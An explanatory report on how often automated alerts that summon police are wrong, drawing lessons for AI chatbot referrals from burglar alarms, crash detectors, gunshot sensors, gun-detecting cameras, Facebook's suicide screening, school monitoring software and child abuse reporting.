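In the suicide example, 71 per cent of referred users really had written about planning or intending suicide. Far fewer of them would attempt it, and fewer still would die.

The earlier American figures work out at about three suicide deaths a year for every 1,000 people with serious suicidal thoughts. At that rate, about 3,200 (0.2 per cent) of the 1.5 million people referred in one week would die by suicide within a year. People who write about a plan are surely at higher risk than the average person with serious suicidal thoughts, but even if their risk were ten times as high, about 98 per cent of the people referred would survive the year without any referral.

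Clinicians can't reliably predict who will attempt suicide. Nelson and colleagues describe clinicians' performance as only slightly better than chance, citing a 2022 study of suicide attempts and a 2025 one in a large health care system. Clinicians can ask patients what they meant, but someone reviewing a flagged chat usually can't. Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict self-harm outside clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys through the day, but both methods depend on what people choose to disclose, and there is little agreement on which signals matter most.

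A referral can still help someone who would have survived, because a person who writes about a suicide plan is suffering and may well want help. If the referral leads to a supportive call, it is reasonable to count every alert about someone who wrote about suicide as correct. But the usual justification for forcing someone to go to hospital is that they are about to attempt suicide, and by that standard most of these alerts would be wrong.

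### What a higher threshold costs

A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most alarming conversations, and for violence the reduction can be large. Suppose the software now catches only 30 of the 100 plotters but wrongly flags one harmless user in 10 million. It flags 130 people. After review by the same staff as before, 27 plotters and 5 harmless people are referred, so the share of correct referrals rises from 14 per cent to 84 per cent.

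But at the higher threshold, 73 of the 100 plotters go unreported, compared with 19 at the lower one. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off, writing that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives" (recall is another word for sensitivity). It had earlier found that some content got past its blocks because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

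The Verily study found something similar, although it compared different filters rather than one filter at two thresholds. On the simulated messages, OpenAI's moderation tool raised only one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages. Its developers never designed it to find neglect or psychosis, which explains some of those misses, but it also missed about a third of the messages about suicide. Its low rate of false alarms didn't carry over to the Nvidia messages, where it wrongly flagged about one harmless message in ten.

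A higher threshold also removes some kinds of false alarm better than others. It will exclude much mild venting, but a vivid fictional murder scene may score higher than a real plotter's short question about a door lock. The people it misses will often be those who hint at what they mean rather than say it outright.

In the violence example, the lower threshold leads to 54 more referrals of real plotters and 495 more referrals of harmless people, or about nine mistakes for each additional plotter. Many people would accept that ratio if police could stop the attack, but a report may come too late, or police may find nothing to act on. The ratio would matter much less if the software only showed people a crisis number, since a mistake would then waste a few seconds of a harmless user's time.

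## Learn from alarms that already summon emergency services

Police and ambulance services have dealt with automated false alarms for decades, so they have tried most ways of handling alerts that are usually wrong. Burglar alarms have the longest record.

### Burglar alarms

A burglar alarm goes off when a sensor detects movement or an open door. The signal goes to a monitoring company, which phones the premises and calls the police if nobody answers or the person who answers can't give the right code. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94 to 99 per cent of American police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms. False alarms happen when owners forget to enter their codes or when sensors malfunction. In a British study that the paper cites, insects set off 30 per cent of alarms and pets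 another 10 per cent.

A false alarm typically takes about 11 minutes of a dispatcher's time and 20 minutes of two officers' time. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that alarms take 10 to 20 per cent of urban patrol officers' time. Denver's police spent 14,380 hours on false alarms in 2023, according to the City and County of Denver's *Stop false alarms*. People who don't own an alarm bear most of the cost. In Salt Lake City, an alarm owner used to get four free police visits a year, and each household without an alarm paid about $8 a year towards them.

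In a study of California cities, 16,000 alarm responses led to eight arrests. Police departments adapted to false alarms by treating alarms as a low priority. Officers took 40 minutes on average to reach one in Salt Lake City and about two and a half hours in Southern California. That is sensible when so few alarms are real, but it means officers reach the real burglaries just as late. If AI referrals are wrong nearly as often, officers may start to put them off too, including the few about someone who really is about to attack.

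Cities first tried permits and fines. These often cut false alarms for a while, but the effect tends to fade, and cities may collect only about 60 per cent of the fines, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Making monitoring companies ring a second phone number before they call the police cuts alarm calls by 25 to 40 per cent. Fines can also discourage people from using their alarms. An alarm company executive told Security Business (2025) that some customers would leave their systems off for fear of a $500 fine.

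False alarms in Seattle fell by about 60 per cent after the city combined registration, stricter checks by alarm companies and fines, according to the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs. But Seattle still received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4 per cent led to an arrest or a crime report, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. The department now responds only if there is other evidence of a crime in progress, such as video or a witness, and the city bills the alarm company instead of the owner for false alarms.

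Salt Lake City adopted this policy, called verified response, in December 2000. Private guards usually go first, for about $35 a visit, and call the police if they find signs of a break-in. The table shows how many false alarms police dealt with in seven of the cities that adopted the policy.

| City | Year before | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 16,343 | 662 | 530 |
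| Salt Lake City, Utah | 9,439 | 898 | 803 |
| Burien, Washington | 1,041 | 580 | 119 |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 738 | 617 | 562 |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 3,666 (seven months) | 5,979 |
| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,181 | 13,180 |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,411 | 2,334 |

The policy had little effect in most of the Colorado cities, possibly because they enforced it weakly. A senior police official in Broomfield told Blackstone and colleagues that the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms when they weren't busy.

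Salt Lake City's police also began to reach other emergencies sooner. For the most urgent calls, the average time from dispatch to arrival fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002. Urgent calls still took more than 11 minutes in 2001, even though alarm responses had already fallen by 90 per cent, so the department may have needed a year to adjust. Rebuilt highways may also have helped, though the city had fewer patrol officers, which should have slowed responses.

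Critics of verified response worry that burglars will take advantage of it. To test this, Blackstone and colleagues built a synthetic Salt Lake City, a weighted average of other cities that matched the real one before the change. After the change, the real city had about 560 fewer burglaries a year than the synthetic one, a difference equal to 26 per cent of the 2,169 burglaries it had in 2000. They had only nine comparison cities and do not claim that the policy caused the fall. Burglaries also rose at first, reaching 2,512 in 2002. Still, the figures give little reason to think that burglars gained much from the policy in the long run.

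San Jose, California, gave up verified response when it faced a projected 17 per cent rise in burglaries, according to *San Jose, Calif. Drops Verified Response Program After Spike in Burglaries* (Wolfe, 2019), an article in a security trade magazine. An industry spokesman argued that alarms deter burglars who can't tell how close the police are. But San Jose had used verified response since 2011, so it's hard to blame the policy for a rise that came about seven years later.

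Salt Lake City still sends officers straight to panic, robbery and duress alarms, which people set off by hand. Most of the alarms its police now answer are of these kinds, and about 99 per cent of all the alarms they answer are false. So an alarm can be false even when a person raises it.

### Crash and fall detectors

Pendant alarms for older people usually connect to a monitoring centre, where an operator can speak to the wearer before sending help. Apple's phones and watches call the emergency services directly. Their Crash Detection feature, launched in 2022, looks for signs of a severe car crash and places the call if the user doesn't respond within 20 seconds, according to MacRumors (2023). Apple's watches could already detect falls, and KUNC (2023), a Colorado radio station, reports that they had been sending emergency dispatchers a small number of calls when skiers fell.

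The new feature greatly increased the number of automatic calls. Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski areas, received 111 automatic crash calls in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that the county received 71 such calls from skiers on one December weekend, and none was about an emergency. With a sample this small, up to about 4 per cent of such calls overall could still be real. But Trina Dummer, who ran the county's dispatch centre, didn't think it had ever received a real one.

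Her staff checked every call anyway. They rang the phone back, and if the skier didn't answer, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. Dummer told KUNC that the calls were "diverting essential resources away from people who need it". The burden can be heavier in a small county. Cook County, Minnesota, has about 5,200 permanent residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after inmates at the local jail. An official there told Fox Business that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*).

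Apple released an update in November 2022 that it said improved crash detection, but dispatchers in Colorado were still getting false calls in late December, according to MacRumors (2022). A second update followed in December, and the number of calls in Summit County rose again in January. There may have been more skiers, and more of them may have owned new phones, so the rise doesn't prove that the updates failed. Ski resorts put up signs to ask visitors to update their devices or turn the feature off. Dispatchers very rarely saw the problem with Android phones, some of which had offered crash detection for longer, according to Android Authority (2023).

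Some dispatchers wanted skiers to leave crash detection on. In Summit County, Utah, where dispatchers were getting three to five crash alerts a day, supervisor Suzie Butterfield told a reporter that a skier could hit a tree and lie unconscious where nobody could see them. The AppleInsider article explains how the feature could save a life but gives no number of people found sooner.

One rescue could justify many false calls. If each of the 524 calls in January took ten minutes of somebody's time, the total was about 87 hours, and most people would think a life worth far more than that. But those hours don't account for anyone whose own emergency call had to wait. That risk would be greater in Cook County, where a single dispatcher has to take both calls.

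Apple's detector failed on ski slopes because it mistook skiers' falls for car crashes. A chatbot filter can make the same kind of mistake with unfamiliar messages, as the Verily filter did with Nvidia's messages. False alarms can also be concentrated in one place. Summit County received more automatic crash calls in January 2023 than OpenAI made police referrals worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's software misread one town's slang or a game popular at one school, a single police department could receive most of the false reports.

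### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood. Software picks out sounds that may be gunfire and locates them by comparing when and from what angle each sound reached several microphones. An employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In New York this took 43 seconds on average in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. SoundThinking's employees dismiss most of the sounds that the microphones pick up.

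Customers can influence the review. In two criminal cases, a ShotSpotter analyst testified that the company changed classifications "per the instruction of the customer" and that police semi-regularly asked it to search for more sounds, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). An alert that police can later ask the company to change is weaker evidence in court and a poorer record of how well the system works.

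#### How many alerts the police could confirm

Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, or about 97 a day. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) reports that officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, or 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. The inspector general's summary gives 9.1 per cent, which is the share of all the alerts.

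SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This argument is circular if the question is whether the alerts are right. The company's objection to the word "false" is stronger, because someone who fires into the air and drives off may leave nothing for an officer to find.

Of the 940 alerts that New York police answered in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), ruled out 47 (5 per cent) and could not settle the other 771. The share of false alerts could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 87 per cent. Officers spent 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm, assuming that only one officer went to each. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle these alerts and that the city therefore pays no overtime.

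The same audit also measured how many real emergencies would otherwise have gone unreported, which the ski counties did not. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Dividing the 427 hours of fruitless searching by 33 gives about 13 hours for each confirmed shooting that only the sensors reported. The true figure may be lower, because police could count a 911 call as confirmation, which made alerts without a call harder to confirm. An AI company could similarly ask how many of its referrals concerned someone whom nobody else had noticed.

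New York's contract with SoundThinking did not count wrong alerts against the company. It required a score of at least 90 per cent, which the city calculated as

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

Sending more alerts raises this score even if every extra alert is false. In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78 per cent. If it had sent another 165 alerts about fireworks without detecting any more shootings, it would have scored 90 per cent. The auditors advised the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the police disagreed. In February 2025, the comptroller returned the renewal for procedural reasons, according to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025).

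#### Faster to gunfire, slower to other calls

Gunshot sensors bring police sooner. In New York, officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor shots. The real difference is probably larger, since people may hesitate before they call. *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* describes a Northeastern University study that also found faster detection and arrival in Chicago and Kansas City, but no gains in public safety. The study was the largest evaluation of the technology at the time, and one of the researchers wrote in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that Chicago's decision to cancel its contract made sense.

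Two earlier studies cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General found similar results. Mares and Blackburn found that police in St. Louis responded to 80 per cent more reports of gunfire after they began using the sensors, with no significant fall in crime attributable to the sensors. Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found that the sensors had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. If faster arrival saved many gunshot victims, homicides should have fallen, although a small number of lives saved might not show up in a county's total.

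Time spent on alerts leaves officers less time for other calls. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) compares changes in 911 responses in Chicago police districts that had ShotSpotter with changes in districts that didn't have it yet. After the system arrived, officers took 23 per cent longer to set off for 911 calls and 13 per cent longer to reach them, and they were less likely to make an arrest. Vogel (2024), in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, reports these delays as about one minute in setting off and nearly two minutes in arriving. Topper and Ferrazares published a later version of their paper in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2026.

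These results weaken the New York police's argument that officers on patrol can take the alerts without extra cost. A city may pay no overtime, but somebody who calls about a break-in waits longer. The study is the best evidence here of how automated referrals could harm uninvolved people. The effect would not be the same size for a chatbot company that sends a city one report a month, because Chicago's police received about 97 alerts a day and treated them as high-priority calls.

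Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024. In areas that had had them, police then reached the most urgent calls that didn't involve gunfire an average of 4.2 minutes faster, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* dismisses this as a before-and-after comparison that cannot show what caused the change. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* adds that the city doesn't record response times reliably and that the analysis used different periods for crime and response times. The criticism is fair, and the gain is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the city installed the sensors, so something besides the shutdown probably contributed.

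Frequent alerts can also change how police treat people nearby. Chicago's inspector general found evidence that some officers viewed and approached people differently in areas with many alerts. Officers recorded stopping 1,740 people in connection with particular alerts, though only about 2 per cent of alerts led to a recorded stop. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study of Chicago and Kansas City, reports that it found no increase in police enforcement compared with 911 calls. *Operational Agency* recounts that Chicago settled a class action in August 2025 by agreeing that an alert alone does not justify stopping or patting down anyone.

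### Cameras that look for guns

The schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software to look for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. When the software detects a possible gun, trained safety staff immediately review the alert and either validate or cancel it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). They are supposed to notify the police only if they validate it. Guns are rare at schools, so most alerts are likely to be false. If each camera wrongly flagged one object a year, staff would review about 19 false alerts a day.

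On 20 October 2025, the software misidentified an empty crisp packet as a gun and flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The safety staff quickly saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal didn't know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the packet. He told a local television station that about eight police cars had come, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. County officials called for a review of how the school used the system and why Allen was handcuffed, according to Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for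 a gun*.

The company and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. The software sent a doubtful image for human review, and the reviewers reached the right answer, but the cancellation did not reach everyone who had seen the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the district ordered retraining. The newspaper also reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found no racial bias in the system's mistake (Allen is Black), and that the district said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

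Someone could pass on a mistaken AI referral in the same way. Suppose a company alerts a parent about a teenager, and a reviewer later decides the messages were song lyrics. By then the parent may have called 911. To stop the response, the company would have to reach the parent, and the parent would have to reach the dispatcher, before the officers arrived. Even then, the officers might still want to see the teenager.

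### Why a chat is harder to check than an alarm

An alarm signals an event at a known place, so a guard can look for a broken window and a ski patroller can look for an injured skier. An alert about a chat is harder to check because it concerns what someone may be thinking or planning. An officer can visit and ask, but can learn very little from a denial. The person may have been joking, may feel better than they did an hour earlier, or may be hiding a plan because they are talking to the police.

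This makes it harder to find out how often AI referrals are wrong. Police know that nearly all burglar alarms are false because they can usually see whether someone has broken in. After a visit about suicide, they would more often be unable to tell whether the alert was right, like the New York officers who found neither bullet casings nor a firework. If a company counted every visit without an arrest or a hospital admission as a false alarm, it would overstate how often its referrals were wrong.

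Verification also has to work differently for chatbots, where the nearest equivalent to sending a guard is having somebody talk to the user before anyone calls the police. Apple's countdown is a crude version of this, and software can easily ask a chatbot user a similar question. But a skier who says "I'm fine" can nearly always be believed, whereas someone planning suicide has a reason to say the same thing. A trained counsellor or a friend may learn more by asking, but at the scale of the suicide example in the previous section, that would mean over a million conversations a week.

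The harm from a mistake also depends on what the alert identifies. A burglar alarm sends police to a building, and a gunshot sensor sends them to part of a street. False alarms from these systems mostly waste officers' time, although they can also harm people nearby. The camera in Baltimore County picked out one teenager, and officers handcuffed him. An AI referral also picks out one person, and may describe that person to officers as dangerous before they meet.

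## Learn from software that already reports people for what they write

Facebook, most other large online platforms, and the companies that monitor school laptops already report people for things they wrote or uploaded. AI referrals are more like these reports than like burglar alarms.

### How Facebook looked for suicidal posts

For years, Facebook relied on users to report posts by friends who seemed suicidal. In 2017, after several people live-streamed their suicides on the site, it began using software to find posts that nobody had reported.

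A list of keywords didn't work for finding suicidal posts, because people also write that they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. Facebook instead trained the software on posts that users had reported and on its reviewers' decisions about them, according to Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018). The software split each post into short pieces of text and gave each piece a weight. Pieces that appeared mostly in suicidal posts raised the post's score, and pieces that appeared mostly in harmless posts lowered it. Another classifier scored the comments under the post. A random forest, a program that averages the results of many decision trees, then combined both scores with details such as the time of day. If the final score was high enough, the post went to a human reviewer.

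Early versions flagged too many harmless posts to be of much use to the reviewers. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, credits the later improvement to training on better examples of harmless posts. These were posts that had worried another user but that reviewers had dismissed, and many were complaints like the one about homework. A chatbot company could likewise train its software on the cases its own reviewers dismiss.

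The comments are harder to replace, because a conversation with a chatbot has no audience. Facebook called reports and comments from friends and family its strongest signal. When somebody was in imminent danger, friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew offers to talk. A chatbot company has to judge the danger from the user's words alone, though it usually has much more of the user's writing to go on.

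Reviewers could show the person helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. If they thought someone was in imminent danger, they could call the local police, which in the United States usually meant ringing a 911 centre. Facebook also used AI to help locate the person.

### How many welfare checks Facebook prompted

The software led to over 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017, according to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017). By November 2018 the company was reporting 3,500 checks in a year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That figure excludes checks that began with a user's report, as well as Europe, where Facebook had not introduced the system. Two months earlier, Card had put the total at "over 1,000". Unless the number of checks rose sharply in between, one of the two figures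 was probably out of date or counted something different.

Ten calls a day is very few for a site of Facebook's size. It had more than 1.65 billion members in 2016, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Offers Tools for Those Who Fear a Friend May Be Suicidal*, so the software led to roughly two police calls per million members each year. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT works out at about 1,500 possibly suicidal users per million each week. People probably tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post for their friends to read, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, Facebook's numbers show that a company can monitor a huge number of people and send police only a few cases, though they don't show whether it sent the right ones.

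### Why nobody knows how often Facebook was right

Facebook said it did not, for privacy reasons, track the outcomes of its calls to the police, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). It also kept the software's accuracy secret. Its head of safety told NPR that releasing too many details could help people "play games with the system".

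Neither reason justifies withholding the share of welfare checks that found someone in danger. That figure wouldn't identify anyone or help anyone fool the software. Facebook, like OpenAI, would have needed the police to supply it, but the police could have sent totals without names.

The New York Times obtained four police reports, and the results were mixed. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, two people called police about a man live-streaming a suicide attempt, but they couldn't say where he was. Facebook gave police his phone's coordinates, and he was taken to hospital. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called about a man nearly an hour after police had first heard of him, and officers had already found him without a pulse. Police had also already reached a teenager in Macon, Georgia, when Facebook called about her. In Ohio, a woman who had posted that she intended to kill herself told an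 officer she wasn't suicidal, but he told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody.

The two late calls date from May and August 2017, before Facebook announced its new detection software that November, so they are weak evidence about how well the software worked. The Ohio case is the most like a chatbot referral, because it began with a written message and the woman then denied being in danger. The officer may have saved her life or taken her to hospital unnecessarily, and the police report isn't enough to tell which.

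Critics wanted Facebook to meet medical standards when it screened posts for suicide risk. Mason Marks, a doctor and health law scholar, argued that the company was practising medicine and that regulators should require evidence that the screening was safe and effective. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), he concluded that the risks were high, the benefits were unclear and Facebook should do less of this screening. Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, praised the goal but called for outside review and informed consent, according to *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* (CBS News).

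Facebook replied that the software did not measure anyone's mental health or collect health data, and that it preferred to err on the side of offering help quickly. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, called the case for medical regulation misguided and alarmist. The request for evidence is reasonable whether or not Facebook was practising medicine, which is a question for lawyers. The demand for consent is harder to meet, because some of the people in most danger would refuse.

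The US Department of Veterans Affairs did measure outcomes. Its software scans veterans' medical records, and the department offers appointments to those the software flags as high risk. Because the department also treats these veterans, it could find out what happened to them. Early results showed fewer deaths among veterans in the programme than among those outside it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The department offers people health care rather than a police visit, so its results can't be used to defend Facebook's calls.

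### What Indian police report about Meta's alerts

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still asks emergency services to check on users, but its *Suicide prevention* gives no outcome figures. Police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, who have received Meta's alerts since 2022, do publish outcome figures. They received nearly 740 alerts between January 2023 and mid-June 2024 and counted 457 lives saved (Greater Kashmir, *UP Police, Meta help prevent 457 suicides in 1.5 yrs*). Their count had reached 1,597 by November 2025 (Srivastava, 2026, *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man*) and 3,011 six months later (The Tribune, *UP cops prevent suicide in 8 minutes after Meta alert*).

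The police were therefore counting about 26 lives saved a month at first and about 235 a month by the end. Meta may have begun sending far more alerts, or the police may have begun counting a larger share of them as lives saved. The police can't know how many of these people would have died without a visit.

Some of the people officers reached appeared to be in serious danger. In October 2025, officers found a 19-year-old who had already tied a noose and had a bottle of poison under his pillow. The next month they reached a 22-year-old who had swallowed camphor tablets on video and whose parents had no idea anything was wrong. But officers also went door to door with a photograph of a student, which gave her neighbours reason to think she was suicidal. When officers found her, she said she had posted a video with tablets to get more views.

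The officers Srivastava interviewed had learned on the job how to counsel people, and one said there was no standard procedure. A senior officer worried about what would happen if someone they had rescued tried again a month later. The count of lives saved doesn't include later attempts, because it stops on the night of the visit.

### How school software sends its alerts

American schools monitor a much more narrowly defined group than Facebook does. Gaggle, one of the largest companies in the business, checks what students write on school accounts and devices, including at night and at home. It covers about 6 million students in 1,500 school districts. Its software sends a screenshot of anything worrying to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, the reviewers phone school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers,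 Gaggle may ask police for a welfare check, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

Bark and GoGuardian offer similar products. Bark's software sends alerts to schools and parents. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* reported that it covered more than 5 million children. GoGuardian lets schools send alerts to parents and emergency responders outside school hours. In Baltimore, police responded to GoGuardian's alerts when school staff weren't available, according to WHYY.

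Who receives alerts at night and on weekends matters, because the counsellor who knows the student is usually asleep or off duty. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, surveyed teachers whose schools monitor students outside school hours, and 37 per cent said police received alerts directly (*Hidden Harms*, 2022). In a CDT interview described by LAist, a parent said that police were contacted about her son's device before she was, and he was then questioned for an hour.

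CDT also found that 44 per cent of teachers knew of at least one student at their school whom police had contacted because of monitoring. One incident at a large school could lead dozens of teachers to answer yes, so this doesn't mean police contact is common among students. Fewer teachers and students reported police involvement in the 2024 survey than a year earlier, according to CDT (2024).

### How many school alerts are false

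Monitoring companies rarely publish their error rates, so the best figures come from school districts that reporters investigated.

| District | Period | Alerts | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | 12 months | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10 per cent of all students |
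| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Nearly 1,000 | 281 were about suicide and 168 about harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary holds |

The Lawrence and Polk figures come from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), another Associated Press investigation, and the others from Bryan and Lurye. More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. About a third of the Lawrence alerts deserved some attention, a much better rate than police get from burglar alarms, though an alert can deserve attention without anybody being in danger. But Gaggle's own staff check alerts before they reach the school, so the two thirds that were non-issues had probably passed human review.

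Vancouver's software flagged one student in ten in a year, while Polk County's safety programme received about one alert a year for every 800 students, so the two districts can't have been counting the same thing. The Polk programme, where the district's officers work, probably saw only the most serious cases. That would help explain why about one in seven of its alerts led to an involuntary hold, a share that wouldn't apply to a district like Vancouver.

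False alarms also take time from the people who are supposed to help. In the Neosho, Missouri, school district, the head of counselling spent about a quarter of his working hours on alerts, and other counsellors spent about a third, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts triggered by students researching suicide for a class.

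Even an accurate alert can reveal something a student wanted to keep private. In the Vancouver records, at least six students may have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, dropped Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. A chatbot company that notifies parents could do the same harm even if its message left out the conversation, because the parent will ask what it was about.

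### Arrests and rescues

In Tennessee in August 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was strip-searched, and they couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

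Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But a new Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately. The software and the law worked badly together because the software found careless remarks that no adult would otherwise have seen, and the law gave staff little discretion to ignore them.

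A Florida case more closely resembles a chatbot company's referral over violence, because the school played no part in reporting it. A girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software flagged the comment, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

School alerts have also brought help in time. One night in Neosho, a 16-year-old texted a friend that she planned to overdose on her anxiety medication. The school's software alerted the head counsellor, who called the police. An officer woke the girl's mother, who would probably have slept until morning without the alert. The girl had already taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to hospital, according to The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens*.

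The same article describes three officers arriving around midnight at a house in Connecticut to question a 17-year-old. The software had flagged a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life. A school counsellor later said she had felt she had to call the police, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had been hurt.

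The Neosho case shows that an alert can reach someone during an overdose. To find out whether monitoring reduces suicides overall, researchers would have to compare many similar districts with and without it, because student suicides are too rare for a few districts to show a difference. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software lowers rates of suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. RAND still considered the software potentially useful, according to K-12 Dive.

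RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that schools turned to software because they were short of money and staff. The same shortages make it hard for them to answer more alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers, told reporters that alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly what the district would have paid for one extra counsellor.

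### How reports of child abuse images reach investigators

Online platforms report child sexual abuse material on a far larger scale. In the United States, these reports go to a single clearinghouse, the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). When a platform finds an illegal image, its report may include the image, details of the user and information about the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to a law enforcement agency, which decides whether to investigate.

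The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), or about 58,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each report, far less than an investigation takes, would keep about 1,200 reviewers busy all year, assuming the same working hours as in the earlier example.

OpenAI's reports have risen especially fast. It filed 947 in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory. OpenAI counted 75,027 in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is about 700 a day, about 300 times the rate at which OpenAI refers people to police over violence.

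The number of people reported is smaller than the number of reports. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it sends further reports when it learns more about a serious case. Investigators therefore have to work out which reports belong together before they can tell how many suspects they have.

Incomplete reports are even harder to sort. Senator Chuck Grassley is leading an inquiry into eight companies, including Meta and the gaming platform Roblox, over inadequate reporting. The companies submitted about 17 million reports, many without the details investigators need, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*, a summary of other outlets' coverage. If a report lacks the user's location or a description of what the company saw, an investigator can't easily tell whether it concerns a child who is being abused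 now or an old picture that thousands of people have shared.

Before the recent surge, NCMEC was already struggling to follow up on the reports it received. The Verge's *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle* describes a report by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, that called for better technology at the CyberTipline.

### Why companies send too many reports

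American law requires platforms to report the child abuse material they find. Suppose a platform's software finds an image that might be illegal but probably isn't. If the company knowingly fails to report a real case, it can be fined, and the public may learn that it could have helped a child. It faces no comparable penalty for reporting a harmless image.

Let p be the chance that the case is real, L the company's expected loss from staying silent about a real case, and c the cost of filing a report. The company saves money by reporting whenever

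p × L > c, or p > c / L

If filing a report costs a company $1 and failing to report a real case would cost it $100,000 on average, the company saves money by reporting anything with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real. (These amounts are made up for illustration.) If investigators also spend $200 of staff time on each report, and finding a real case is worth $100,000 to society, reporting is worthwhile for society only if the chance is above about 1 in 500. The company ignores the $200 because somebody else pays it.

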